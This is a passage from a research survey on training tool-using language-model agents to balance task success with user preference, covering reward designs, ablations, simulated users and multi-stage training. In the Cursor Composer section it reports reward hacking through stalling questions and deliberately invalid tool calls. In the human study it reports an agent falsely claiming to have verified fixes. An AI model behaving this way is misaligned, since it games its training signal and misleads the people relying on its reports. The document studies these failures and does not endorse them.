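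To explain this, they suppose that one objective favours the first response in a pair with probability 0.8 and another favours it with probability 0.3. Whatever probability the model assigns, it must differ from at least one of these by 0.25 or more, so the pair always provides a training signal, whereas a pair on which the objectives agree stops providing one once the model agrees with them. But a label can keep pushing on the model without improving it. If the model settles at 0.55, the two objectives push equally hard in opposite directions. Liu, Liu and colleagues would call that cancellation, but it may simply be the compromise that equal weights imply.

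The two papers may disagree because they combine the objectives differently. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* studied conflict in training that adds weighted losses. Vu and colleagues used an update rule from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) that adjusts conflicting gradients in search of a direction that improves every objective. Conflicting data may therefore harm training that adds weighted losses but help a method designed to handle conflict. Neither team compared the two methods under the same conditions, trained on tool calls, or collected labels from people. In the experiments of Vu and colleagues, reward models supplied both the labels and the scores for the final comparison.

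Another option is to learn only from dominance, without choosing a compromise between the rewards. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train a model to satisfy all the dominance relations in a group at once, without using a weighted sum. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four restaurant responses, six put B above A and C above D. Their method raises the combined probability of those six and doesn't favour any one of them.

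They tested it on a small program-writing task with 60 tests, where it reached a 90% chance of passing every test in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. GRPO with a reward for the share of tests passed reached that level in only seven of the 15 runs, even with 512,000 programs. In one version of the task, GRPO passed 98% of the tests on average while almost never passing the one test that required two rules at once.

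In that task, some program passes every test, so the model never has to choose between tests. Similarly, a restaurant booking often allows a response that combines a correct call with a message people like, and dominance would rank that response above all four in the example. Until the model produces such a response, dominance doesn't rank B against C, and the developer needs another way to rank a correct booking above a popular message, such as a weight or a conditioned reward.

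## What happens when a tool-using agent is trained on task success and user preference together?

The training runs described so far either combined tool correctness with rule-based rewards or combined learned scores on tasks without tools. A few teams have trained a tool-using agent on both task success and some form of user preference. To learn how adding the preference reward affects task success, a developer needs to compare an agent trained on success alone with one trained on both, measuring both qualities in each. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this comparison.

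Task success is a looser standard than the tool-correctness reward described earlier. It depends on the task's outcome, so an agent can make several faulty calls, recover from them and still receive the full reward.

### Questions to the user as tool calls

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters, on two kinds of task. In one, the agent searches a code repository for the functions that a bug fix would have to change. In the other, it answers difficult research questions using one tool to search and another to open pages. In both, it can also call `ask_user`, a tool that sends a question to a user simulated by GPT-5-Nano.

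A language model first removed most of the details from the prompts, cutting the average coding prompt from 194 words to 11. The simulated user has the full prompt and can answer questions about it. Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about how the agent should ask, such as one question at a time, multiple-choice questions only, or no questions at all. Training used 12 of these preferences. The other eight, reserved for testing, are stranger and include questions in capital letters and questions that contain a joke. All 20 preferences concern how the agent talks to the user, not which other tools it uses or what they cost.

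The reward is a plain sum of three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{prod}} + R_{\text{proact}} + R_{\text{pers}}$$

$R_{\text{prod}}$ measures task success. $R_{\text{proact}}$ adds 0.05 if the user could answer every question from the full prompt. It subtracts 0.1 for each question the user has to think about and then cannot answer, and 0.5 for each question that would require the user to do some work, such as reading code. $R_{\text{pers}}$ adds 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference. Otherwise, it subtracts 0.1 for a question that isn't concise enough, 0.5 for asking several questions at once when the user wants one, and 1 for asking any question when the user wants none. Simple counting or text rules check six of the 20 preferences, and a language model judges most of the others.

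The software clips the total reward to the range from 0 to 1 before computing GRPO's advantages, which changes the balance between task success and user preference. The table shows five invented rollouts for a user who wants one question at a time, assuming a solved task earns 1 and a failed one earns 0.

| Rollout | Success | Effort | Preference | Sum | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, one easy question | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.10 | 1 |
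| Solved, two easy questions at once | 1 | +0.05 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Solved, one easy and one laborious question at once | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, one easy question | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Failed, two easy questions at once | 0 | +0.05 | −0.50 | −0.45 | 0 |

The third rollout solved the task but earned less than the fourth, which asked one well-judged question but failed. The bonuses are tiny, but the penalties are large enough to cancel the entire reward for success. Clipping also removes the bonuses from the best rollout, so they affect the reward mainly when the agent fails or has a penalty to offset.

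### Removing one reward at a time

Sun and colleagues repeated the training without the effort reward, without the preference reward, and without either. The table gives three scores for each task. "Success" is the F1 score for the functions found, or the percentage of research questions answered correctly. "Low effort" is the percentage of sessions in which the agent asked little of the user. "Preference" is the percentage of sessions in which the agent respected the user's preference, out of those in which it asked something.

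| Rewards in training | Code: success | Code: low effort | Code: preference | Research: success | Research: low effort | Research: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| Success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Success and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
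| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Training for success alone made the agent worse at respecting preferences, by 11.6 points on code and 16.6 on research, while its success rose on both. Adding the two user rewards more than reversed these losses with little effect on success. Compared with the success-only agent, the agent trained on all three rewards scored 0.5 points lower on success in the coding task and 1.2 points higher in the research task.

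Adding the preference reward without the effort reward lowered success by 3.4 points on code and about 2.5 on research. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent with no incentive to ask good questions asks many poor ones instead of asking about whatever is blocking its progress. If they are right, the effort reward repaired the loss by improving the agent's questions.

The clearest trade-off in the table is between the two user rewards. On code, the agent trained on all three rewards scored 11.6 points lower on effort than the agent trained without the preference reward, and 5 points lower on preference than the agent trained without the effort reward. Some conflict is to be expected, because some users want at least three questions, and asking more questions makes it more likely that one will be laborious to answer. On research, both differences almost disappear.

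Two features of the scoring make the comparison harder to interpret. A wrong answer to a vague prompt counts as high effort if the agent asked nothing, because the user has to find and correct the mistake. Higher success can therefore raise the effort score by itself. The preference score leaves out sessions without questions, so agents that ask at different rates are scored on different sets of sessions. The published scores also don't include the spread between training runs, so a gap of half a point in success is weak evidence of a real difference.

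The experiment removes rewards but doesn't test intermediate weights, so it can't trace a Pareto front. Sun and colleagues chose the penalty and bonus sizes from a smaller comparison that counted the agent's questions. The agent asked 4.65 questions per task with neither penalties nor bonuses, 0.81 with penalties alone and 1.10 with both, while the share of good questions rose from 51% to 93%. That comparison has no figures for task success.

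Training on task success alone also eroded preferences the agent had initially respected. Without the preference reward, compliance with an unseen preference for questions wrapped in JSON fell from nearly 100% to about 30% during training. A more capable model doesn't necessarily follow preferences better, either. GPT-5 nearly matched the fully trained agent on code, scoring 55.8, but respected the user's preference in only 13.0% of the sessions in which it asked a question.

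Training may have made the agent slightly worse at handling precise prompts. On complete bug fixes, where the agent edits the code and has to pass tests, the fully trained agent solved about 36% of 100 vague tasks, up from 29% before training. With the original, precise prompts, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. This drop can't be attributed to the user rewards, because the agent had trained mainly on vague prompts and never on complete fixes, and the test didn't include an agent trained only on task success for comparison.

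### Preferences about which tools to use

A user may care less about how the agent asks questions than about where it sends their data or how much it spends. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained for preferences of this sort at the chip company NVIDIA. Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solves problems by calling search tools, a code interpreter and other language models, some of them much larger than itself. They trained it with GRPO and this reward:

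$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M(\tau) \cdot P & \text{if rollout } \tau \text{ solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$M(\tau)$ is a list of numbers describing the rollout. It contains the number of calls to each tool, whether the task was solved, and the cost and time, with their signs reversed so that cheaper and faster rollouts score higher. The software rescales each entry to run from 0 to 1 across the rollouts for the same task. $P$ is a list of weights, each between 0 and 1, for how much the user cares about each entry. The reward is the sum of the entries weighted by $P$. For many tasks, "solved" means that the database ends in the right state, the agent touched the same entries as a reference solution, and it passed on the required information. For questions with a short answer, GPT-5 compares the answer with the reference.

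This is a conditioned reward of the kind described earlier, since preference counts only after success. A language model, not a person, supplied the preferences by writing pairs of instructions and weights, and a second model checked that the instructions matched the weights.

In the paper's example, an employee with confidential files and spare computing power asks the agent to avoid outside services as far as possible. The weights are 1 for local search and for two models the employee can host, and 0 for everything else, including accuracy. Suppose one rollout solves the task with three local searches and no outside calls. A second solves it with six local searches and four calls to OpenAI's o3 model, each sending part of the problem. A third fails without using any of the preferred tools. If the counts for the two hosted models are equal across the three rollouts, the rewards are 0.5,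 1 and 0. Training therefore favours the second rollout, even though it made the outside calls the employee wanted to avoid. The reward increases with local searches but can't penalise outside calls, because weights can't be negative.

The next table compares systems that can call the same tools and models. The preference score comes from separate tests in which each question includes an extra instruction about the user's preferences.

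| Model in charge | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost per task | Preference: HLE | Preference: FRAMES | Preference: τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents | 25.3 | 43.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents | 34.6 | 62.3 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 cents | 40.2 | 63.4 | 73.5 |
| ToolOrchestra's trained model | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents | 46.7 | 68.4 | 79.5 |

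HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions, and FRAMES consists of questions that need several Wikipedia articles. The costs are averages over both benchmarks. The reported results show a clear joint improvement, with the trained model better than its starting point in every column.

The preference score depends partly on success, because it is 0 for any task the agent fails. But success doesn't fully determine it, since GPT-5 solved fewer tasks than the untrained Qwen model and still had higher preference scores. The score also rises with every additional call to a preferred tool, so a system can score well by calling that tool more often than it needs to, which is the same problem as in the employee's example.

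Su and colleagues report no run without the preference reward, so their results can't show whether it helped task success, hurt it or made no difference. The reward weights vary from one training example to the next, but the published scores average over them and so don't show the balance between success and preference.

A narrower experiment suggests that tool choice can change without task success improving. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), an agent operates a computer either by clicking on the screen or by calling tools, and a single bonus for tool use was enough to change which it chose. The bonus reflected the developers' wishes, not a user's. On 48 held-out tasks, the bonus turned no failure into a lasting success. Between 98% and 100% of the agent's tool calls ran without an error, yet none of its 23 attempts at a pattern-based find-and-replace had the intended effect. Rewarding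 an agent for choosing the tools a user likes may be fairly easy, but it doesn't teach the agent to fill in the arguments correctly.

### Satisfaction, vouchers and customer service

Customer service seems the natural place to combine the two rewards, because a refund is either right or wrong and a customer is either content or not. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, worked on complaints about food deliveries at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The agent replies to a customer over as many as 15 turns and decides whether to offer a voucher. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, plays the customer, with a personality and a set of demands drawn from real business records. The advantage of each turn comes from three rewards:

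$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(R_{\text{sat},i} + R_{\text{turn},i,t} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{voucher}_{i,t}\big)$$

$R_{\text{sat}}$ is the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of conversation $i$. $R_{\text{turn}}$ is a language model's score for turn $t$, based on a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each principle in a list that includes empathy and company rules. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ when the agent offers a voucher. Norm is GRPO's normalisation, applied over all the turn rewards after the three parts are added.

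A controller adjusts $\lambda$ automatically after each step. It compares the share of conversations with a voucher against a target of 30%, then raises or lowers the penalty according to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change.

The satisfaction score reflects both whether the agent resolved the problem and how the customer feels. Success and preference have therefore merged into one number before training begins, and the food-delivery results can't show them in conflict. What they can show is how satisfaction relates to cost. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent with the harder mix of customers:

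| Training | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| Imitation of good conversations | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| All three rewards | 2.74 | 30.8% |
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed voucher penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Turn scores only | 2.42 | 41.2% |

Without the voucher penalty, the agent gave away more vouchers but satisfied its customers slightly less. Gao and colleagues describe that agent as maximising satisfaction through compensation, which fits the voucher rate but not the satisfaction score. The 0.14 difference in satisfaction is not much larger than the variation between test runs, about 0.10 for the full method, so it may be noise. With the fixed penalty, the agent gave away fewer vouchers and customers were less satisfied, which is closer to what one would expect.

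Training on the turn scores alone gave the lowest satisfaction of the four reinforcement-learning runs in the table, although its conversations scored slightly higher for logic than those from training with all three rewards (10.21 against 10.07 out of 12). Rewarding what a language model judged to be a well-conducted conversation was evidently not enough to satisfy a simulated customer. That run removed the satisfaction and cost rewards together, so it doesn't show the effect of removing either one alone.

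A more useful result for tool calling comes from τ²-bench, where the team tested the food-delivery agents without further training on the benchmark's tasks. The food-delivery training raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 44.7% to 47.4% on retail tasks, from 16.0% to 28.0% on airline tasks and from 17.5% to 24.6% on telecom tasks. A score that the team takes as a sign of more precise tool calls rose from 337 to 355 on retail tasks and stayed at 75 on airline tasks. Rewarding satisfaction in one business evidently didn't reduce task success in three others. But the team didn't repeat this test with a reward removed, and it didn't measure satisfaction on these tasks.

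Other teams train customer service agents on task success alone. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task according to its instructions and 0 otherwise, and argues that complicated rewards can discourage an agent from trying things out. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, finding that naively designed rewards for individual turns lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. Those rewards were meant to help the agent finish its task, so an extra reward can lower success even when the user and the developer want compatible things.

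An agent rewarded only for task success may reach the goal at the user's expense. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer can also carry out diagnostic and repair steps. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports that under ordinary PPO training, early gains came largely from guiding the simulated customer through repairs while the agent used its own tools less. Unlike the simulated customer, a real one may hang up if asked to restart a phone too many times. A modified training method kept the agent using its own tools and raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

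### Whether simulated users judge as people do

The preference scores in all three main studies come from language models, so their value depends on how well those models stand in for people. Sun and colleagues tested this in two ways, first by replacing GPT-5-Nano with four other simulators after training. On the coding task, success stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but the effort score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 and the preference score from 83.3 to 95.9. They describe the variation as small, which is fair for success. The effort and preference scores, however, varied more across simulators than they did between some reward combinations, although every simulator rated the agent well above the starting model's scores.

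They then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three anonymous agents on 100 complete bug fixes, which produced 300 evaluations:

| Measure | Starting model | Trained on all three rewards | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 70.0% | 71.0% | 85% |

The trained agent's overall rating was 0.3 points higher than the starting model's, and it resolved almost the same share of problems. Its rating was also close to GPT-5's, though it resolved far fewer problems. This is the best evidence in these studies that a preference reward from simulated users can raise real users' ratings without lowering task success. It doesn't fully test the trade-off between preference and success, because nobody rated the agent trained only on task success. The participants could also see a complete description of the problem and a reference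 fix, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

During training, the agent asked very few questions that required work from the simulated user. In the human study, however, it asked more high-effort questions than either of the other two agents, and some participants complained of excessive or generic questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated users and real people estimating effort differently. Even so, participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They said the agent had followed their preferences in 67.7% of sessions, compared with 89.3% in simulation, although the tasks differed. Some also noticed the agent claiming to have verified a fix when the tests couldn't run, which none of the three rewards checked for.

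The timing of a simulated user's rating also matters. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, once when the agent delivered its work and again after checking the website. On failed tasks that should have changed the site, the average fell from 3.55 to 2.39. A reward based on the first rating would therefore reinforce failures the user hadn't yet noticed. A reward based on the second would penalize some correct behavior. When the user had asked only for a draft or for a chance to review, and the agent correctly stopped, satisfaction fell to 1.86 because the site showed no change.

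Two studies compared simulated and human users on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulator with people on 165 airline and retail tasks and kept the agent and the success reward the same, so any difference came from the users. It also surveyed both kinds of user about the agent's performance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for human ones in its subtitle. Both studies concern the evaluation of agents. An unreliable judge is a bigger problem in training, because the agent can learn to exploit its errors.

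### Learning from real users

The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the behaviour of customers rather than simulated users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. The company releases a version of Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, and can ship an updated version about five hours later. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

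These measures mix success with preference, since a programmer may delete an edit because it is wrong or ugly. Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward's formula or compare their agent with one trained on success alone, so we can't tell from the gains how the two were balanced.

The team describes two ways the agent exploited the reward. In one, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the agent learned to use them to put off risky edits. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply without intervention, so the team changed the reward.

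In the other exploit, Composer learned to send invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided the negative reward. The exploit came from this discard rule rather than from user preference, and the team fixed it by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

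## Do large training runs gain tool skill at the expense of preferred answers?

Composer mainly writes code, while a general-purpose model also has to book tables, explain tax forms and advise people who have lost a job. Its developers usually train these skills on separate sets of prompts with separate rewards, so the main risk is that training on one skill weakens another, rather than that two rewards conflict over the same response.

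Developers can train a model on different kinds of prompt in successive stages, mix them all in one stage, or train separate specialist models and combine them afterwards.

### The alignment tax

This worry predates tool calling. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences to produce InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this an alignment tax, meaning the skill a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. They removed much of the loss by mixing updates on ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and this didn't make people like the answers less.

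Those tests involved no tool calls, and they showed preference training damaging other skills. Developers now use reinforcement learning for tool use as well, which could make models worse at satisfying human preferences. Sun and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their agent, trained on task success alone, became worse at respecting users' preferences.

### Qwen3, measured after each stage

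*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has unusually useful measurements, because it follows a single 32-billion-parameter model through its training and includes both tool benchmarks and a preference measure. The training had four stages:

1. The model imitated worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science.
2. It practised on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, using GRPO.
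3. It learned from further examples to answer either with or without written reasoning.
4. It went through reinforcement learning on more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring.

The fourth stage used rewards for both tool use and human preference. For tool use, the model carried out complete multi-turn interactions and received feedback from real execution. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preference data scored the answers. The table gives results with written reasoning switched on.

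| Measure | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (preference) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| BFCL, version 3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ToolUse, the team's own test | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

Preference and tool-calling scores both rose in stage 4. They also rose with written reasoning switched off, from 88.5 to 92.8 on Arena-Hard and from 61.5 to 63.0 on BFCL. Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult requests, so it only approximates what people would prefer.

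The model did get worse at competition mathematics and programming, which is something like an alignment tax. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened its specialised abilities, and they accepted this in exchange for versatility.

Preference and BFCL scores moved in opposite directions only in stage 3, when Arena-Hard rose by 2.6 points and BFCL fell by 0.6. That stage trained only by imitation, so a preference reward can't have caused the fall. ToolUse, the team's own tool test, rose by 7.1 points in the same stage. In stage 4, ToolUse rose by 15.1 points and BFCL by 1.9. ToolUse may resemble the training tasks more closely than BFCL does.

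### What a comparison of stages leaves out

Stage 4 changed the data, the rewards and the total amount of training at once. A model that practises tool calls will probably get better at them even if something else in the mixture is holding it back. If the same stage without preference prompts would have produced a ToolUse score of 90 instead of 85.5, then preference training lowered the score by 4.5 points. The published table can't show whether this happened, and it is equally possible that the preference prompts helped.

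To measure how preference prompts affect tool skill, a developer would have to run the training stage twice from the same starting point, once with those prompts and once without. If both runs have the same length, preference prompts displace tool prompts, and a lower tool score may only reflect less practice. This comparison is the relevant one for a company with a fixed budget. To test whether the two kinds of training interfere with each other, the developer would have to add the preference prompts to an unchanged set of tool prompts, which takes more compute. Any loss in tool skill would then be due to interference.

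Comparing two finished models is even less informative. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares NVIDIA's new Nemotron 3.5 Super with the older Nemotron 3 Ultra. The new model scores higher on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark (52.7 against 34.3) but lower on all three customer-service domains of τ²-bench (73.2 against 83.0 for telecom, for example). The lower τ²-bench scores may be due to the new model's smaller size, 120 billion parameters against 550 billion, rather than to a tradeoff between chat quality and tool skill. The new model also does better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

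In the same table, a rival model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has the highest chat score of all seven models (61.0) and the highest average across the three τ²-bench domains (86.1). A model can evidently do well at both chat and tool use, though GLM's developers may have sacrificed some performance on either measure to achieve this.

### One stage after another

NVIDIA has tried several arrangements of tool training and human-feedback training in less than a year. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it first trained on all tasks with checkable rewards, then on software engineering alone, because those rollouts are slow to generate. It trained on human feedback last, to improve the quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a model meant to run on local machines, NVIDIA describes human-feedback training followed by several stages of tool-heavy tasks. One of these stages used a simulated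 tool server and raised the model's score on the 500 public MCP Atlas tasks from about 48 to 56. That score doesn't show whether the tool training undid anything the model had learned from human feedback.

The order of the stages matters because the last one makes the final changes to the model. If that stage doesn't reward well-written messages, the only safeguard against worse messages is GRPO's penalty on drift, if the developer uses one.

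*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains a model on one domain at a time, argues that this danger is small. Later stages rarely harmed earlier skills and sometimes improved them. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning's resistance to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on new ones. The loss of coding skill in DeepSeekMath does not contradict this, because that model was learning from fixed text and not from rewards on its own attempts.

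The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), repeats the claim about resistance but adds a repair step, which implies that later stages can do harm. The team uses the best intermediate model in each domain to teach the current one, in order to recover losses that can occur as the training environments become more complex.

### Everything in one stage

In a mixed stage, every batch contains many kinds of prompt, each with its own scorer, and the software updates the weights once for the whole batch. NVIDIA first trained on all its environments at once for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), although it still described human-feedback training as a separate part of the process. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, reports that agentic and reasoning scores rose steadily through a run whose environments included chat and general tool use. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA applied checkable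 rewards and human-feedback rewards in the same stage.

Mixing partly protects against interference. If an update from booking prompts would make the model's answers curter, the chat prompts in the same batch cancel part of it. Any conflict between the two kinds of prompt remains, but the model ends up with a compromise instead of favoring whichever kind it trained on last.

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA says that mixing domains in one training stage also dilutes the learning signal for each domain and makes the domains harder to balance. The mixed stage used batches of 8,192 rollouts, with 16 for each prompt, so each batch had 512 prompts. NVIDIA lists 15 kinds of task, so an equal split would give each about 34 prompts per batch.

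Dilution, where tool calling gets too few prompts, is a different problem from conflict, where training goals interfere with each other. A run 15 times as long would give tool calling as many prompts as a dedicated run, and might show no loss. But both problems look the same in a finished model's scores.

### Specialists combined into one model

By 2026, several developers had responded by training separate specialists. DeepSeek had combined reasoning, tool use and alignment in one reinforcement-learning stage for its V3.2 model. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then used them all to teach a single model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including one for general tool use and another for human preference.

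The simplest way to combine specialist models is to average their weights. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), both averaging and fine-tuning on one domain after another often lead to a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain may degrade another. The team attributes the effect to the methods, because averaging can disrupt structures that each specialist relies on.

The usual alternative is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The model in training, called the student, receives a prompt and writes its own response. The software chooses the specialist for that kind of prompt as the teacher, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. In NVIDIA's version, token $y_t$ receives the advantage

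$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities under the teacher and the student, and $c_t$ is the prompt with everything written so far. Suppose the student gives the correct date in a booking call a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%. The advantage is log 3, or +1.10, and training makes the date more likely. If the student starts its message with an apology that it considers 50% likely and the teacher only 10%, the apology gets −1.61.

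Each token thus gets its own correction, unlike in basic GRPO, but one teacher usually scores the entire response. A tool specialist that scores the restaurant booking also scores the message to the diner, and its own messages may be curt.

NVIDIA used two rounds of this method for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teachers. The teachers included a specialist in conversational tool use and a chat specialist trained on human feedback.

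| Benchmark | After the mixed stage | After round 1 | After round 2 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (tool use) | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 |

The combined model comes within about a point of the tool-use teacher and slightly exceeds the teacher on long conversations. If tool use and conversation interfered strongly, it should fall well short of at least one of these specialists. This is better evidence than a comparison of stages, because each specialist gives some idea of what the model could have achieved by concentrating on one area. But none of the benchmarks measures which answers people prefer, and a model can follow every instruction in a long conversation while giving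 answers that people find tiresome.

In another result from *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a flaw in the method could easily have been mistaken for a conflict between office work and the model's other skills. Many of the teachers had learned from different data than the student, so they were judging text unlike their own. On GDPVal, a set of office tasks, the student scored 35.3 after distillation, far below its teacher's 49.5. When the student received a little training on the teacher's data before distillation, it scored 46.7.

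Distillation still involves a similar trade-off between skills. While training Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so it divided the distillation into two phases. The first ran for 30 steps and favoured domains that improve quickly and tend to regress later, with 60% of the prompts going to the agentic and reasoning teachers and 20% to the alignment teacher. The second ran for 40 steps and concentrated on chat quality and vision.

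In the second phase, NVIDIA replaced the agentic and reasoning teachers with a frozen copy of the student. The copy has no effect while the student's probabilities match the copy's, but it pulls the student back if its behaviour on those tasks starts to drift. NVIDIA also blended each teacher's probabilities with the student's, weighted 20% teacher and 80% student, to limit how heavily a teacher could penalise a token. The apology in the example above would get −0.17 instead of −1.61. These precautions suggest that the team expected chat training to erode other skills without safeguards.

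Outside the large companies' reports, *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) found that distillation did not prevent a loss in code performance. Its method merges the specialists' weights, then distils from the specialists. Mathematics and instruction following improved, but performance on code fell below that of the merged starting model. The team describes this as a trade-off between domains.

### A habit that spread from tool tasks to conversation

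*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most direct example of interference between tool use and preferred answers. Reflection, the company that built this 501-billion-parameter model, trained one specialist for reasoning and agentic work and another for alignment, which covered safety and conversation. To get the alignment specialist to collaborate with users on practical tasks too, Reflection added tool-use data with a simulated user. Some tasks required the model to ask for details the user had left out.

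After this training, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. It had learned to ask for missing details, such as the time of a booking, and had generalised this to requests where a clarifying question is annoying, such as how to boil an egg.

Reflection responded by adding two graders to its preference reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions that weren't needed, and the other penalised withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. The team weighted each penalty according to how often its grader agreed with human labels, then multiplied the preference reward by the weighted penalties. Reflection reports that the model asked fewer unnecessary questions, but does not say whether it still asked as often when a tool task required it.

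The same team offers a formula for how reinforcement learning strengthens or removes a habit:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1 - \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that show the habit, and $L$ is its log-odds, $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$. $g$ measures how far the habit raises the reward, in standard deviations within the group, and a penalty makes it negative. $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training setup. A habit in half of all rollouts changes about 13 times as fast as one in 2% of them. The examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning therefore matter a great deal, because they determine how common a habit is at the start.

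A related formula, with its constant fitted on one run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. But the formula only describes a habit on prompts where the reward scores that habit. It doesn't predict that a model rewarded for asking a question in a booking task will also ask one in a conversation about eggs.

After training the two specialists, Reflection distilled them into one model. For mixed tool-use data, it used the agentic teacher for 60% of rollouts and the alignment teacher for 40%, because these tasks require both coordinating many tools and paying attention to what the user wants. On a banking test of conversational tool use, the combined model scored 35.1, compared with 26.0 for the alignment teacher. On software tasks, it scored 3.2 points lower than the agentic teacher on DeepSWE but 4.9 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

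Reflection also collected human judgements, which most of these comparisons lack. Raters preferred Beam's answers to those of GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.3% of comparisons. But Reflection's comparison of the combined model with its two teachers includes no preference score, so it can't show whether people preferred the alignment specialist's answers to the combined model's.

### A real trade-off, or too little practice?

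The reported losses were in abilities that the training didn't target. Qwen3's fourth stage was meant to improve tool use, preference and instruction following, among other abilities, and all three improved. Competition mathematics and programming were not among its targets, and both declined. InstructGPT lost skills that preference training didn't exercise and regained most of them when the team mixed pretraining text back in. This pattern suggests that a model mainly loses skills that training stops exercising, and that a developer can avoid most of these losses by keeping enough of every kind of prompt in the mixture.

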